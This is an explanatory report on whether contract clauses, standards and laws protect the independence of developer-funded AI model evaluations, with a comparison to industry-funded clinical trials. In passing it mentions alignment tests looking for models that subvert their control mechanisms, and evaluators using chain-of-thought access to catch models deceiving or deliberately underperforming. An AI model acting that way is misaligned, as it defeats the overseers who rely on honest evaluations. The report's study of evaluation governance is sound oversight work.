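# Do sponsor non-interference clauses protect developer-funded AI evaluations?

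## What is a non-interference clause, and who pays for AI evaluations?

A non-interference clause is a contract term that bars a study's funder from influencing its design, conduct, analysis or reporting. AI developers often pay the organisations that test their models, and such a clause can protect the methods and the write-up. But the developer still chooses the evaluator, controls access to the model and decides whether to invite the evaluator back. How well the clause protects even the methods and write-up depends on whether anyone can check compliance and enforce it.

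Here, an evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a developer's model or reviews the developer's own evidence about it. Some evaluations are dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help someone cause serious harm. One example is the biosecurity organisation SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory work with viruses. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists it among the outside tests of GPT-5. Alignment evaluations test whether a model tends to deceive its developers or users, or to pursue aims they did not intend. Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in deceptive behaviour by AI models, describes one in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to subvert the mechanisms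 meant to control them.

A finding of danger is fairly easy to trust because someone saw the model do the dangerous task, but a finding of no danger may only mean that the evaluator did not try hard enough or had a poor version of the model. Drawing out a model's full ability, which evaluators call elicitation, takes prompts, tools, computing power and sometimes further training. A developer that limits any of these can affect the result before anyone writes a report.

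### The clause, the statement and what happened

Readers of a published evaluation rarely see the contract behind it. They see a no-role statement, which says that the funder had no role in the study but doesn't bind anyone. Neither the contract nor the statement establishes what the two parties actually did. A developer might sign a strict clause and then have a friendly researcher call the evaluator to suggest a more lenient threshold, while another might sign nothing and never try to interfere. The no-role statement could read the same in both cases.

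Evaluators' own policies add to the confusion because they look like contract terms. SecureBio's published principles for model assessment give it control over its methods and over the analysis, interpretation and writing of its public reports. Developers see a report in advance and can flag confidential business information for redaction, but they have "no authority to redact our results to conceal performance or unfavorable findings". This is about as clear as non-interference language gets, but it is a promise from SecureBio to its readers. It constrains a developer only to the extent that their contract repeats it or SecureBio is willing to walk away.

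### Where a funder can affect a study

A funder can affect a study at eight points, listed here in rough order of time.

| Point of influence | What a developer could do there | Does a typical clause cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of evaluator | Pick a tester with a gentle record, or turn down particular staff | No |
| Question | Steer the work towards risks on which the model does well | Seldom |
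| Design | Press for easier tasks or weaker elicitation | Yes |
| Access | Hold back an unreleased model, its reasoning traces or enough time | Seldom |
| Analysis | Argue for leaving out the bad runs | Yes |
| Wording | Ask for a softer conclusion | Yes, though the developer often keeps a right to read and comment first |
| Publication | Refuse, delay or redact the report | Partly: a right of approval can undo the protection |
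| Renewal | Decline to invite the evaluator back | No |

A "typical" clause here means one that uses the usual words "design", "conduct", "analysis" and "reporting", though contracts vary. One could argue that "conduct" includes access, but a developer that merely declines to hand something over has not obviously interfered, and an evaluator would struggle to prove that it had. AEF-1, a standard from a group of evaluators called the AI Evaluator Forum, goes further than the bare clause. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), it requires sufficient technical access, computing power and time, as well as the evaluator's autonomy over scope and methods.

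Editorial control is valuable, but a developer can still limit what an evaluator examines and publishes in ways that a non-interference clause doesn't cover. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit research lab has editorial control over its report on OpenAI's internal alignment tests. However, OpenAI must approve the individual Transluce staff who come on site, decides on each request for further access, and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce also may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the assessment includes at least one such model.

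Sponsor influence over the choice of question is perhaps the easiest kind to overlook, because it looks so much like ordinary planning. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in September 2026 OpenAI published four areas it wants outside assessors to test and seven principles for them to work to. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's terms for the nonprofit evaluator METR, which let METR set its own priorities and choose its own searches and experiments within one selected training run. That run is OpenAI's largest of its kind to date, so it is not an easy target, but METR's freedom begins only after the run is chosen.

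A developer can limit an evaluation without acting in bad faith. When OpenAI prepared to release gpt-oss, an open-weight model that anyone can download and retrain, it asked outsiders to review its worst-case experiments instead of running their own. It explained that few organisations outside the major labs have the infrastructure for such experiments, which is true enough. The reviewers' feedback led to changes in the process. But reviewers can find only the faults that the developer's experiments and records reveal, and OpenAI decided to have the experiments reviewed rather than repeated.

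### Who pays whom

Outside evaluation is a small field with few funders. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards, the documents that developers publish about their new models. Of the 519 evaluations, 68 percent were internal. The same outside organisations recur across developers, and some of them take funding from developers whose models they help to evaluate. The paper covers only what evaluators and funders disclose, so it may well miss some funding.

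OpenAI offers all of its outside assessors direct payment, credits for using its models, or both, though some decline. The company states that payment never depends on results. This removes the most direct incentive to please the company, but the hope of further work remains an incentive.

Evaluators have responded to the offer differently. METR, at one end of the range, has not accepted funding from AI companies, though it does use what it calls "significant free tokens" from them. Tokens are the units of text that developers use to measure and bill model use. METR is funded by donations from foundations, individuals and the UK government's AI Security Institute, among others, and by a small contract with the European AI Office. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, although Elizabeth Barnes wrote in an earlier fundraising post that METR was open to such gifts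 within limits.

Apollo Research, by contrast, generally asks the parties it works for to pay fair market value, because it thinks evaluation should become an industry like others (*Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*, 2025). It takes no payment that depends on the outcome, accepts no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a developer off that developer's evaluation. In January 2026 Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission, with seed investors and a separate product arm that builds tools for monitoring AI agents (Apollo Research, 2026). It is offering those tools first to companies at the frontier of developing or using such agents. The published norms cover grants and investments but do not mention product sales,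 so Apollo could presumably evaluate a developer that also buys its software.

SecureBio requests funding to cover its costs in some engagements with companies and accepts none in others, and it discloses which in every public report. Transluce is taking no payment for its OpenAI pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit known for its AI benchmarks, relies mainly on donors; its *Support us* page lists a single grant of $22.7 million in October 2026 from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving.

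Government institutes also evaluate AI systems. Ten members, including the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, belong to a network now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to its best-practice document, NAAIMES (2026). The institutes are public bodies, so developers do not fund them. UK AISI, the British institute, argues that third-party evaluations often draw legitimacy from the absence of conflicts of interest, "including in choosing which risks to evaluate for". A public body does seem better placed than a contractor to make that choice independently.

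Evaluators that refuse developers' money can still have financial ties to the industry. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members are closely tied to the industry anyway, through wealthy donors, their foundations and staff who move between the two sides. Bak-Coleman is a hostile critic, and such ties don't prove that any finding is biased. But the ties he describes come largely from the organisations' own websites, and *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* also found the funding concentrated in a small set of recurring sources. Developers' money can also reach evaluators in ways that no evaluation contract mentions, such as an acquisition. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, is one of OpenAI's current outside assessors, and Mowshowitz relays a press report that OpenAI had considered buying it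 for over $5 billion, though Goodfire reportedly declined.

### Why access matters as well as money

An evaluator that loses a funder can look for another, but only the developer can provide access to an unreleased model. This is the main reason to treat dependence on access separately from dependence on money. It applies to METR and the government institutes as much as to evaluators paid by a developer, unless a law requires the developer to provide access.

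Access also affects findings directly. OpenAI gave several organisations its models' chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers, and reported that this let them identify cases of deception or deliberate underperformance that they might not have been able to detect otherwise. Without that access, the same evaluators under the same contract might have reported fewer problems, and the no-role statement would still have been true.

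Adan and colleagues distinguish design authority, meaning control over what to test and how, from infrastructure authority, meaning control over the computing power, data, funding and model access that the test needs. They treat a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for the period it covers, since the donor cannot withdraw it at will, and a provider's credits as only partly under the evaluator's control. Among twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025, they found that design authority without infrastructure authority never led to more than partial independence. This result follows partly from their definition of independence, which already includes the ability to keep testing without risk to one's access. Still, their account of the mechanism seems right. A non-interference clause gives an evaluator design authority but not control over access to the model.

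The pressure need not involve a threat. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) imagines an evaluator who worries that he will lose a job offer and the next invitation if his report is anything short of glowing. He writes accordingly, though nobody tells him what to write. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 cannot deal with the influence of future access on present findings, and it is hard to see how any clause about the conduct of a single study could.

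OpenAI's control over access gives it leverage over the assessors in its current programme. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in November 2026 as "embedded" assessors, who work with internal systems. The company's chief executive had promised such evaluators "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a safety researcher's objection that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. That may be sincere, but it also means that the assessors are writing their first reports while hoping for better access later. Transluce expects a broader assessment in early 2027, but the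 two sides have not finalised the terms, so it will probably be drafting its findings on OpenAI while still negotiating with the company.

Developers need evaluators too. If a developer dropped a respected evaluator after a harsh report, people would infer that the report was the reason. That gives a well-known organisation some protection, though a small or new one has less. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should own no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Financial independence is achievable. Taken strictly, the operational requirement would rule out anyone who needs Anthropic's permission to see an unreleased model, including METR, to which Anthropic has begun to give employee-like access.

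### Three tests for a term

Whether a particular term protects an evaluation depends on whether it binds the developer, whether it reduces bias, and whether outsiders can check it. A contract with a remedy for breach binds the developer, unlike a policy page or a statement that the developer had no role. A binding term can still leave the findings just as biased if the bias came from the choice of evaluator or the limits on access. Outsiders may be able to check a term by reading the contract, seeing where the redactions are, or repeating some of the tests.

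A payment rule can be enforceable even if it reduces bias only slightly and outsiders can't easily check it. OpenAI's rule, for example, is that no payment depends on results. This would be binding if written into a contract. It probably reduces bias a little, because it removes the most direct reward for a favourable finding, but evaluators may still hope to have their contracts renewed. Outsiders mostly have to take the rule on trust, because OpenAI's sample terms make the agreement itself confidential.

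## What do current contracts, standards and laws require?

Most contracts between developers and evaluators are custom and confidential, so outsiders know them mainly through excerpts, announcements and evaluators' own policies. The most detailed public wording is probably OpenAI's, which gives the company the right to approve what an evaluator publishes. OpenAI's newer pilot agreements give evaluators more control over their reports, but not over access. Evaluators have also written a common standard, but developers don't have to follow it. European laws and official codes come closest to requiring independent evaluators, while California and New York mainly require developers to disclose how they use outside testing.

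### What OpenAI's 2025 excerpts let an evaluator publish

OpenAI published the excerpts in November 2025 to illustrate its agreements for testing models before release. They consist of a clause on publications, a definition of confidential information, and a list of exceptions to confidentiality. In most of them, the evaluator is the "Supplier" and its results are "Supplier Work Product".

Under the publication clause, an evaluator may use its results for research, academic, scientific or educational purposes. Depending on the agreement, the evaluator either keeps this right or OpenAI licenses it back, which suggests that OpenAI sometimes owns the results. The use must not be commercial and must not disclose confidential information without OpenAI's prior written permission. The evaluator must also submit the work for OpenAI's "review and approval in writing" before publishing or disclosing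 anything. OpenAI can therefore refuse publication, and the clause sets no deadline for its answer and no limit on its grounds for refusal.

The agreement defines confidential information to include the evaluator's own work product and the agreement's terms, as well as OpenAI's products, finances, customers, technology and research. This is broader than an ordinary confidentiality clause, which protects what one party tells the other. The evaluator must keep all confidential information secret and use it only to perform its services for OpenAI. The exceptions are information that is already public, that the evaluator already had, or that it properly got from someone else.

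So if an evaluator discovers that a model can help with a cyberattack, the finding is confidential from the moment it is made. The publication clause lets the evaluator publish it if OpenAI agrees. If OpenAI refuses, the evaluator would probably have to keep the refusal confidential too, since it could hardly explain what OpenAI had refused without revealing the result.

Unreleased models get extra protection. OpenAI's confidential information includes its "Non-Public Models", their outputs, and anything the evaluator created or discovered by using them. A model counts as non-public if OpenAI has not released that version to the general public by the evaluator's proposed publication date. If an evaluator tests a model in secret in June and OpenAI releases the same version in August, this part of the definition would not prevent the evaluator from writing about it in September, but the publication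 clause would still require approval. However, evaluators often test early snapshots, and the definition expressly includes "versions and snapshots". If OpenAI releases a later version instead, results on the earlier one stay confidential under this wording.

This could restrict disclosure of the most serious findings. If an evaluation persuaded OpenAI that a model was too dangerous to release, the model would remain non-public, so the evaluator would need OpenAI's permission to tell anyone why.

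The two-year limit comes from the list of exceptions. That excerpt refers to a "Researcher" and a "Receiving Party" and never to a "Supplier", so OpenAI probably uses it in a different kind of agreement. Under its more generous terms, confidentiality ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, which the recipient must protect for as long as they remain trade secrets. A researcher can also include information in a non-commercial publication if OpenAI approves it in writing or if the information comes from a version that OpenAI has made generally available. A researcher with this clause can therefore publish findings on a released model without asking OpenAI, whereas a supplier with the publication clause has to ask every time.

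For an unreleased model, the researcher must get approval or wait two years. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol in less time than that, so a warning about GPT-5 delayed that long would have had little practical use. The excerpt also allows disclosures that a law or court requires, as long as the researcher tries to limit them and lets OpenAI take part in the proceedings.

OpenAI promises that payment never depends on results. This promise appears in the post that accompanies the excerpts but not in the excerpts, so it is unclear whether the agreements contain it. Under the promise, OpenAI can provide fixed fees and credits but not a bonus for a reassuring report.

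### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI says non-disclosure agreements let it share non-public information that evaluators need. It says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and tries to enable publication that advances the understanding of safety without compromising confidential information or intellectual property.

The approval right gives OpenAI more power than it needs to address these concerns. The concerns are real, since an evaluator can misunderstand how a developer configured a model, and a report on biological weapons could itself contain dangerous details. But a right to comment would be enough to catch errors, and a right to redact a defined list of information would be enough to protect secrets. "Factual accuracy" is also a broad ground for objecting to a report, because whether an evaluator drew out a model's full ability is a factual question, and in a dangerous-capability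 evaluation it may be the main thing in dispute.

OpenAI lists reports by METR, Apollo and the security company Irregular that were published after OpenAI reviewed them. The list is evidence that OpenAI does grant approval, but it cannot show how many reports OpenAI refused or how much it changed.

The excerpts OpenAI chose to publish from its agreements with evaluators contain no non-interference clause, though the full texts could. OpenAI describes its independent evaluations as open-ended testing in which outside teams apply their own methods. That may well be accurate, but the excerpts are about protecting OpenAI's information, and none of them protects the evaluator's judgement.

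### Redaction in place of approval

The terms of OpenAI's 2026 pilots are better for evaluators. According to Apollo's summary, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo may tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions and their ability to assess them. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of the pilot.

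Apollo's terms bar it from publishing information from its discussions with OpenAI's employees unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that a team skipped a safety test. If Apollo can find the gap in the test records, it can report it. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. There is a decent case for the rule, because employees can be wrong and an offhand remark is weak evidence, but it also gives OpenAI a say over findings that nobody wrote down.

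Transluce has similar terms, plus a process for disputes. Disagreements about access or redactions go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also go directly to the committee, which will receive the complete, unredacted findings. These include results on internal-only models, which Transluce may not publish, so people with some authority over the company will at least receive them. However, the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance and has no duty to tell the public.

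It is less clear what happens if an evaluator refuses a requested redaction. Transluce writes that OpenAI has the right "to request" redactions, which sounds like a right to review, but Transluce also lists this right among the restrictions on its editorial control. If OpenAI can insist on a redaction, it has a limited right of approval. Transluce promises to disclose any meaningful effect of redactions on its conclusions, which suggests that it expects OpenAI to get at least some of the redactions it requests.

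OpenAI's September 2026 principles for outside assessors, as Constantin reported, would also give developers time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings. Computer security researchers customarily do something similar, telling a company about a flaw and waiting for it to issue a patch. The delay makes sense when an evaluator has found a way around a model's safeguards, because immediate publication would help attackers. It makes less sense when the finding is that a model deceives its overseers, because attackers can't readily use that, and the delay mainly lets the developer announce the problem and its solution together.

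Anthropic's arrangement with METR seems to leave more power with the evaluator. Anthropic states that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their publication, and that METR's team of six can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic could still have a right to redact the results, so readers may not see all of them. Anthropic says it cannot share everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it shows the information to evaluators and relies on them to share evidence and reasoned conclusions.

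Google DeepMind has said more about how it works with outside evaluators than about its contract terms with them. In technical reports on earlier Gemini models, it wrote that outside groups produced their reports independently and that its own experts were available to discuss methods and findings. This is closer to a sponsor's statement that it had no role in a study than to a contract term.

### Who controls the methods

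Evaluators, not developers, have written most of the public language on methods. The main document is AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. According to Transluce's *Governance*, the AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce founded and chairs, released AEF-1 on December 4, 2025. It comes with a checklist on which evaluators record the conditions they worked under.

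SecureBio helped develop AEF-1, and its own principles are an example of the standard in practice. They cover AEF-1's main subjects: access and resources, conflicts of interest, analytic autonomy, transparent methods and results, and protection of sensitive information.

SecureBio asks developers for a version of the model as close as possible to the one they will deploy. It also asks for versions without safety filters or safety training, because testing a model that refuses to answer reveals little about what it could do if someone bypassed the refusals. SecureBio can't compel a developer to provide any of these versions, but it can disclose which ones it tested and state in its public report when its access was insufficient. The risk of a published complaint is a mild deterrent to withholding a model.

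SecureBio also protects its test questions, because scores stop measuring what they should if a developer trains a model on those questions or very similar ones. It keeps holdout sets that it shares with no outside party and regularly compares models' performance on these and on its other questions. A large gap would suggest that a model had already seen the other questions. For private tests outside the holdout sets, SecureBio withholds solutions and scoring information from developers. It reports only overall statistics, so that a developer can't work out which tasks to improve on. It also plants "canary strings", distinctive text that makes leaked questions easier to find online.

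The contract bars the developer from training on any of this material, and SecureBio can use its holdout sets to detect a breach without the developer's help. Few other terms in this field come with a comparable check.

SecureBio's redaction rules are narrower than those in OpenAI's 2025 excerpts. SecureBio withholds protected intellectual property and information that could help someone cause harm. To decide what is dangerous, it uses an existing list of topics that models should refuse to discuss, consults academics, civil society and governments, or does both. It does not let developers redact unfavourable findings, and if it redacts something itself, it states whether the redaction materially affects the conclusions.

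These principles seem hard to reconcile with an approval right. SecureBio has tested several OpenAI models before release. If it did so under the terms in the 2025 excerpts, OpenAI could have withheld approval for an entire report without redacting any of it. SecureBio may have negotiated better terms, and it has published reports separately from developers, including one on GPT-5.5. But its promise to publish applies to results "where public disclosure is appropriate", so a report could go unpublished without breaking that promise.

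The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, set out developers' account of good practice in a technical report on third-party assessments, published in August of that year. According to the report, developers' internal teams typically assess a model's capabilities first and then the measures meant to contain them, and outside assessments can support both stages. The web version groups the functions of outside assessments under confirmation (checking a developer's claims), robustness (bringing methods that don't depend on the developer's) and supplementation (contributing expertise the developer lacks).

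The report's summary recommends "methodological independence", which an evaluator could have even if all its income came from the developer. The summary also recommends outside assessments only "where appropriate", which is a sensible qualification in a technical guide but lets the developer decide when an assessment is appropriate. AEF-1 and the industry report agree that evaluators should use their own methods, but differ on how much more independence requires.

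### Which ties count as conflicts

AEF-1 bars a developer from exercising "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator. It requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts short of control, such as an ownership stake in the evaluator or a staff member who also works for the developer. The standard evidently allows developers to pay evaluators, since SecureBio follows it and takes developers' money for some assessments.

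Bak-Coleman found several gaps in these rules. One checklist item is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or its direct competitors. Someone who left the developer last month can truthfully answer no, as can someone with a job offer from it. By contrast, the journal PNAS asks its authors about interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman's best example is METR's assessment of Anthropic before Anthropic's stock market listing. One evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the entry for simultaneous employment was "No". He links to METR's own disclosures, so METR does not appear to have hidden the talks, but a reader who relied on the checklist answer would have missed them.

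He also raises the issue of competitors' influence over evaluators. AEF-1 prevents OpenAI from controlling an evaluator of OpenAI's models, but does not expressly prevent Anthropic from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not stop the assessment. An evaluator partly owned by a rival has a reason to be too harsh, which is a less familiar form of bias. When American heart associations write clinical guidelines, a panel member with a tie to a maker of a competing product may discuss a recommendation but not vote on it.

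Most of these gaps look easy to close. The forum could add a few lines to the checklist asking about the past four years, pending job offers and competitors' control. It could also ask about siblings' shares, which Bak-Coleman complains would escape the checklist. Stakes that an evaluator's donors hold in AI companies are harder to deal with, because a small evaluator may struggle to find out what a foundation or a wealthy individual owns.

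The AI Evaluator Forum has since asked for more in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a September open letter whose signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The letter would bar developers from owning or governing evaluators that work inside them, and bar those evaluators from having "other significant commercial business" with the developers. It also asks developers to limit the scope of non-disclosure agreements and to let evaluators speak directly to the developers' boards. It calls for evaluators to be protected from retaliatory lawsuits and to keep their funding even if their conclusions are unflattering. An ordinary non-interference clause does not cover the renewal of funding.

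Jacob Steinhardt, Transluce's chief executive, signed the letter in a personal capacity. Eight weeks later Transluce announced a pilot with OpenAI that falls well short of what the letter asks for. The letter asks for the access that a developer's highly privileged employees have. In the pilot, OpenAI decides on each of Transluce's requests, and Transluce acknowledges that its access is not "employee-level". Accepting the pilot may have been the right decision, since limited access is better than none. But the pilot suggests that even the organisation chairing the forum can't get a developer to accept the forum's minimum.

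The table compares the main terms.

| Term | OpenAI's 2025 excerpts | Transluce's 2026 pilot at OpenAI | SecureBio's principles | AI Evaluator Forum's 2026 letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Evaluator needs OpenAI's written approval; one excerpt exempts results on released models | Evaluator has editorial control; OpenAI sees the report first | SecureBio publishes its own report where it considers disclosure appropriate | Developer allows release of findings and evidence |
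| Redaction | OpenAI can withhold any confidential information, which includes the results | OpenAI may request redaction of intellectual property and other non-public information | Only dangerous information and protected intellectual property | Time-limited, and only for intellectual property, customer data, privacy, security and public safety |
| Unreleased models | Results confidential unless OpenAI agrees | No published results on internal-only models | Tests them before release and reports which versions it had | No special exception |
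| Payment | Never depends on results, according to OpenAI's post | None, apart from computing costs, equipment and workspace | Costs or nothing; never depends on results | Never depends on results, and continues after a harsh report |
| Who has to comply | Parties to the agreement | Parties to the agreement | SecureBio | Nobody, unless a developer agrees |

Developers have begun to set their own conditions on evaluators' ties. The protocols for OpenAI's embedded assessments include conflict disclosures and "cool off periods". These periods could address some of the job moves that worry Bak-Coleman, depending on how long they last and whom they cover. Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026), which sets the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks, provides for outside review of the company's risk reports in certain circumstances. When it introduced the policy,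 Anthropic said it would choose reviewers who know AI safety research well, have an incentive to be candid, and have no major conflicts of interest. Anthropic both chooses the reviewers and decides which conflicts are major.

Anthropic's current list of evaluators, which includes METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, tests how strictly Anthropic applies such conditions. In December 2025, Anthropic and Accenture announced a joint business group to bring Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to Accenture's clients. Accenture is enormous and does not depend on Anthropic for its survival, so it might satisfy a rule against financial dependence. It would have much more trouble meeting the forum's rule against other significant commercial business. Whether Accenture qualifies therefore probably depends on which rule is applied.

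### What the law adds

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, but not to use outside evaluators. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, has stronger language on outside evaluation. Signing is voluntary and gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta declined.

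According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the Code requires independent external assessors in some circumstances. Broadly, a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for serious risks in addition to its own tests. The signatory is exempt if the model is at least as safe as, or similarly safe to, one that has already passed assessment, or if the signatory looked early for qualified evaluators and found none. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty. Both exceptions are understandable in a field with so few evaluators, but they depend heavily on the developer's own account of how safe its model is and how hard it looked.

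The Code also requires signatories to give the Commission's AI Office any available reports from outside evaluators, while respecting confidentiality obligations and the evaluators' control over publishing their own findings. Recognizing that control is useful, but a contract like the one in OpenAI's 2025 excerpts leaves an evaluator very little of it, and the contract's confidentiality terms would be among the obligations that signatories must respect.

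It remains uncertain what "independent" means in practice. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that risk management standards refer to independent review in general terms and offer little guidance on how to secure it. It adds that the problem is worse for AI because evaluations are costly and often need privileged access. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents a report from an AI Office workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence. The report can inform later rules but imposes no duties.

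California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers of frontier models must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. When they deploy a new frontier model, they must also summarise how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer could apparently comply by reporting that it used none. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement before passing the bill. The law sets no conditions on who pays the evaluators, picks them or approves their reports.

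One provision of SB 53 could give a developer's no-role statement some legal weight. It forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that called a test independent after rewriting its conclusions might be liable. The provision is aimed at developers, so it would probably not apply if only the evaluator made that claim in its own report. The attorney general would also need to learn of the interference, which is difficult when the contract and drafts are confidential.

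New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Amendments agreed at the signing brought it close to California's law. It requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Like California's law, it does not require an independent audit, though an earlier draft did. Neither law would stop a developer from signing an agreement with a full approval right.

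US federal policy has relied on guidance and pledges. The 2024 generative AI profile from NIST, the US standards agency, is voluntary, although *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* groups it with the EU Code as requiring independent assessors under specified conditions. More recently, developers including Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as fulfilling its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz, who is critical of the programme, finds this plausible. If OpenAI is right, a developer can keep the pledge while choosing the evaluators, deciding what they may see and barring them from publishing results on its internal models.

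## Do company-funded clinical trials favour the company?

Clinical trials funded by a drug or device company favour its product more often than other trials do. Company-funded trials do as well as others on most standard quality checks and better on one, so careless methods don't explain the gap. Part of it may be innocent, since companies have good reason to test products that are likely to work. But companies also choose comparisons that suit their products and, at least for psychiatric drugs, publish their successes more readily than their failures.

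The match with AI is imperfect, but medicine has something that AI evaluation lacks: thousands of trials of similar products under different funders.

### What the Cochrane review found

The standard evidence is a 2017 review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, published by Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical research. It includes 75 papers that compared company-funded studies with others. Such a paper might gather the trials of one class of drug, sort them by funder and count how many favoured the drug. Together the papers cover more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. The review's searches ended in 2015, but nothing has replaced it, and *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which accompanies the current guideline for trial protocols,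 still cites its figures.

The main results are risk ratios, which divide how often something happens in one group by how often it happens in another, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. For example, *Comparing the Clinical Trial Characteristics of Industry-Funded Trials and Non Industry-Funded Trials* (Hughes, Van Bakel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 1,533 randomised trials from three leading medical journals. The main result was positive in 572 of 697 company-funded trials (82.1 percent) and 449 of 835 others (53.8 percent), a risk ratio of about 1.53. This comparison does not adjust for other differences between the groups, such as that 81 percent of the company-funded trials tested drugs, against 50 percent of the rest.

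The Cochrane review's pooled ratios are smaller.

| Company-funded studies compared with others | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on efficacy | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
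| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

If 50 of every 100 independently funded studies had favourable efficacy results, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 of every 100 company-funded studies did. The confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, would be about 59 to 69. The reviewers rated the quality of this evidence as moderate and that of the evidence on conclusions as low. Another nineteen papers examined the apparent size of the products' effects, but they reported it too differently to combine. The review therefore shows that company-funded studies have favourable results more often, but not how much better they make a product look.

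The evidence on harms comes from only four papers, and the reviewers rated its quality as very low. It is too imprecise to show whether company-funded studies report reassuring safety results much less often than other studies or almost three times as often. This gap matters for AI because a dangerous-capability evaluation is more like a search for side effects than a test of whether a drug works, in that the funder usually hopes it will find nothing. A sloppy test of whether a drug works can hurt the company by hiding a real benefit, but a sloppy search for side effects, like weak elicitation, tends to produce the result the funder wants.

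The 0.83 in the table means that conclusions matched results less often in company-funded papers than in independently funded ones. If they matched in 90 of every 100 independently funded papers, they would match in about 75 of every 100 company-funded ones. A typical mismatch would be a paper that describes two drugs as equally good after a trial designed to show that the new one was better failed to do so. A non-interference clause might help prevent this if the company had pressed for the more favourable wording.

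### How a well-run trial can favour a product

Cochrane reviewers normally judge a trial with a risk-of-bias tool. According to *The Cochrane risk of bias assessment tool 2 (RoB 2)*, the current version covers five areas: how the researchers randomised patients, whether treatment departed from the plan, missing data, how they measured the outcome, and whether they picked which result to report. These checks test whether the researchers answered their question correctly, so a trial can pass them all even if the question suits the sponsor.

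Lundh and colleagues found roughly this. Company-funded studies were no worse on randomisation, follow-up or selective reporting of outcomes, and they more often had adequate blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment. The reviewers concluded that there is an industry bias that the standard checks cannot explain.

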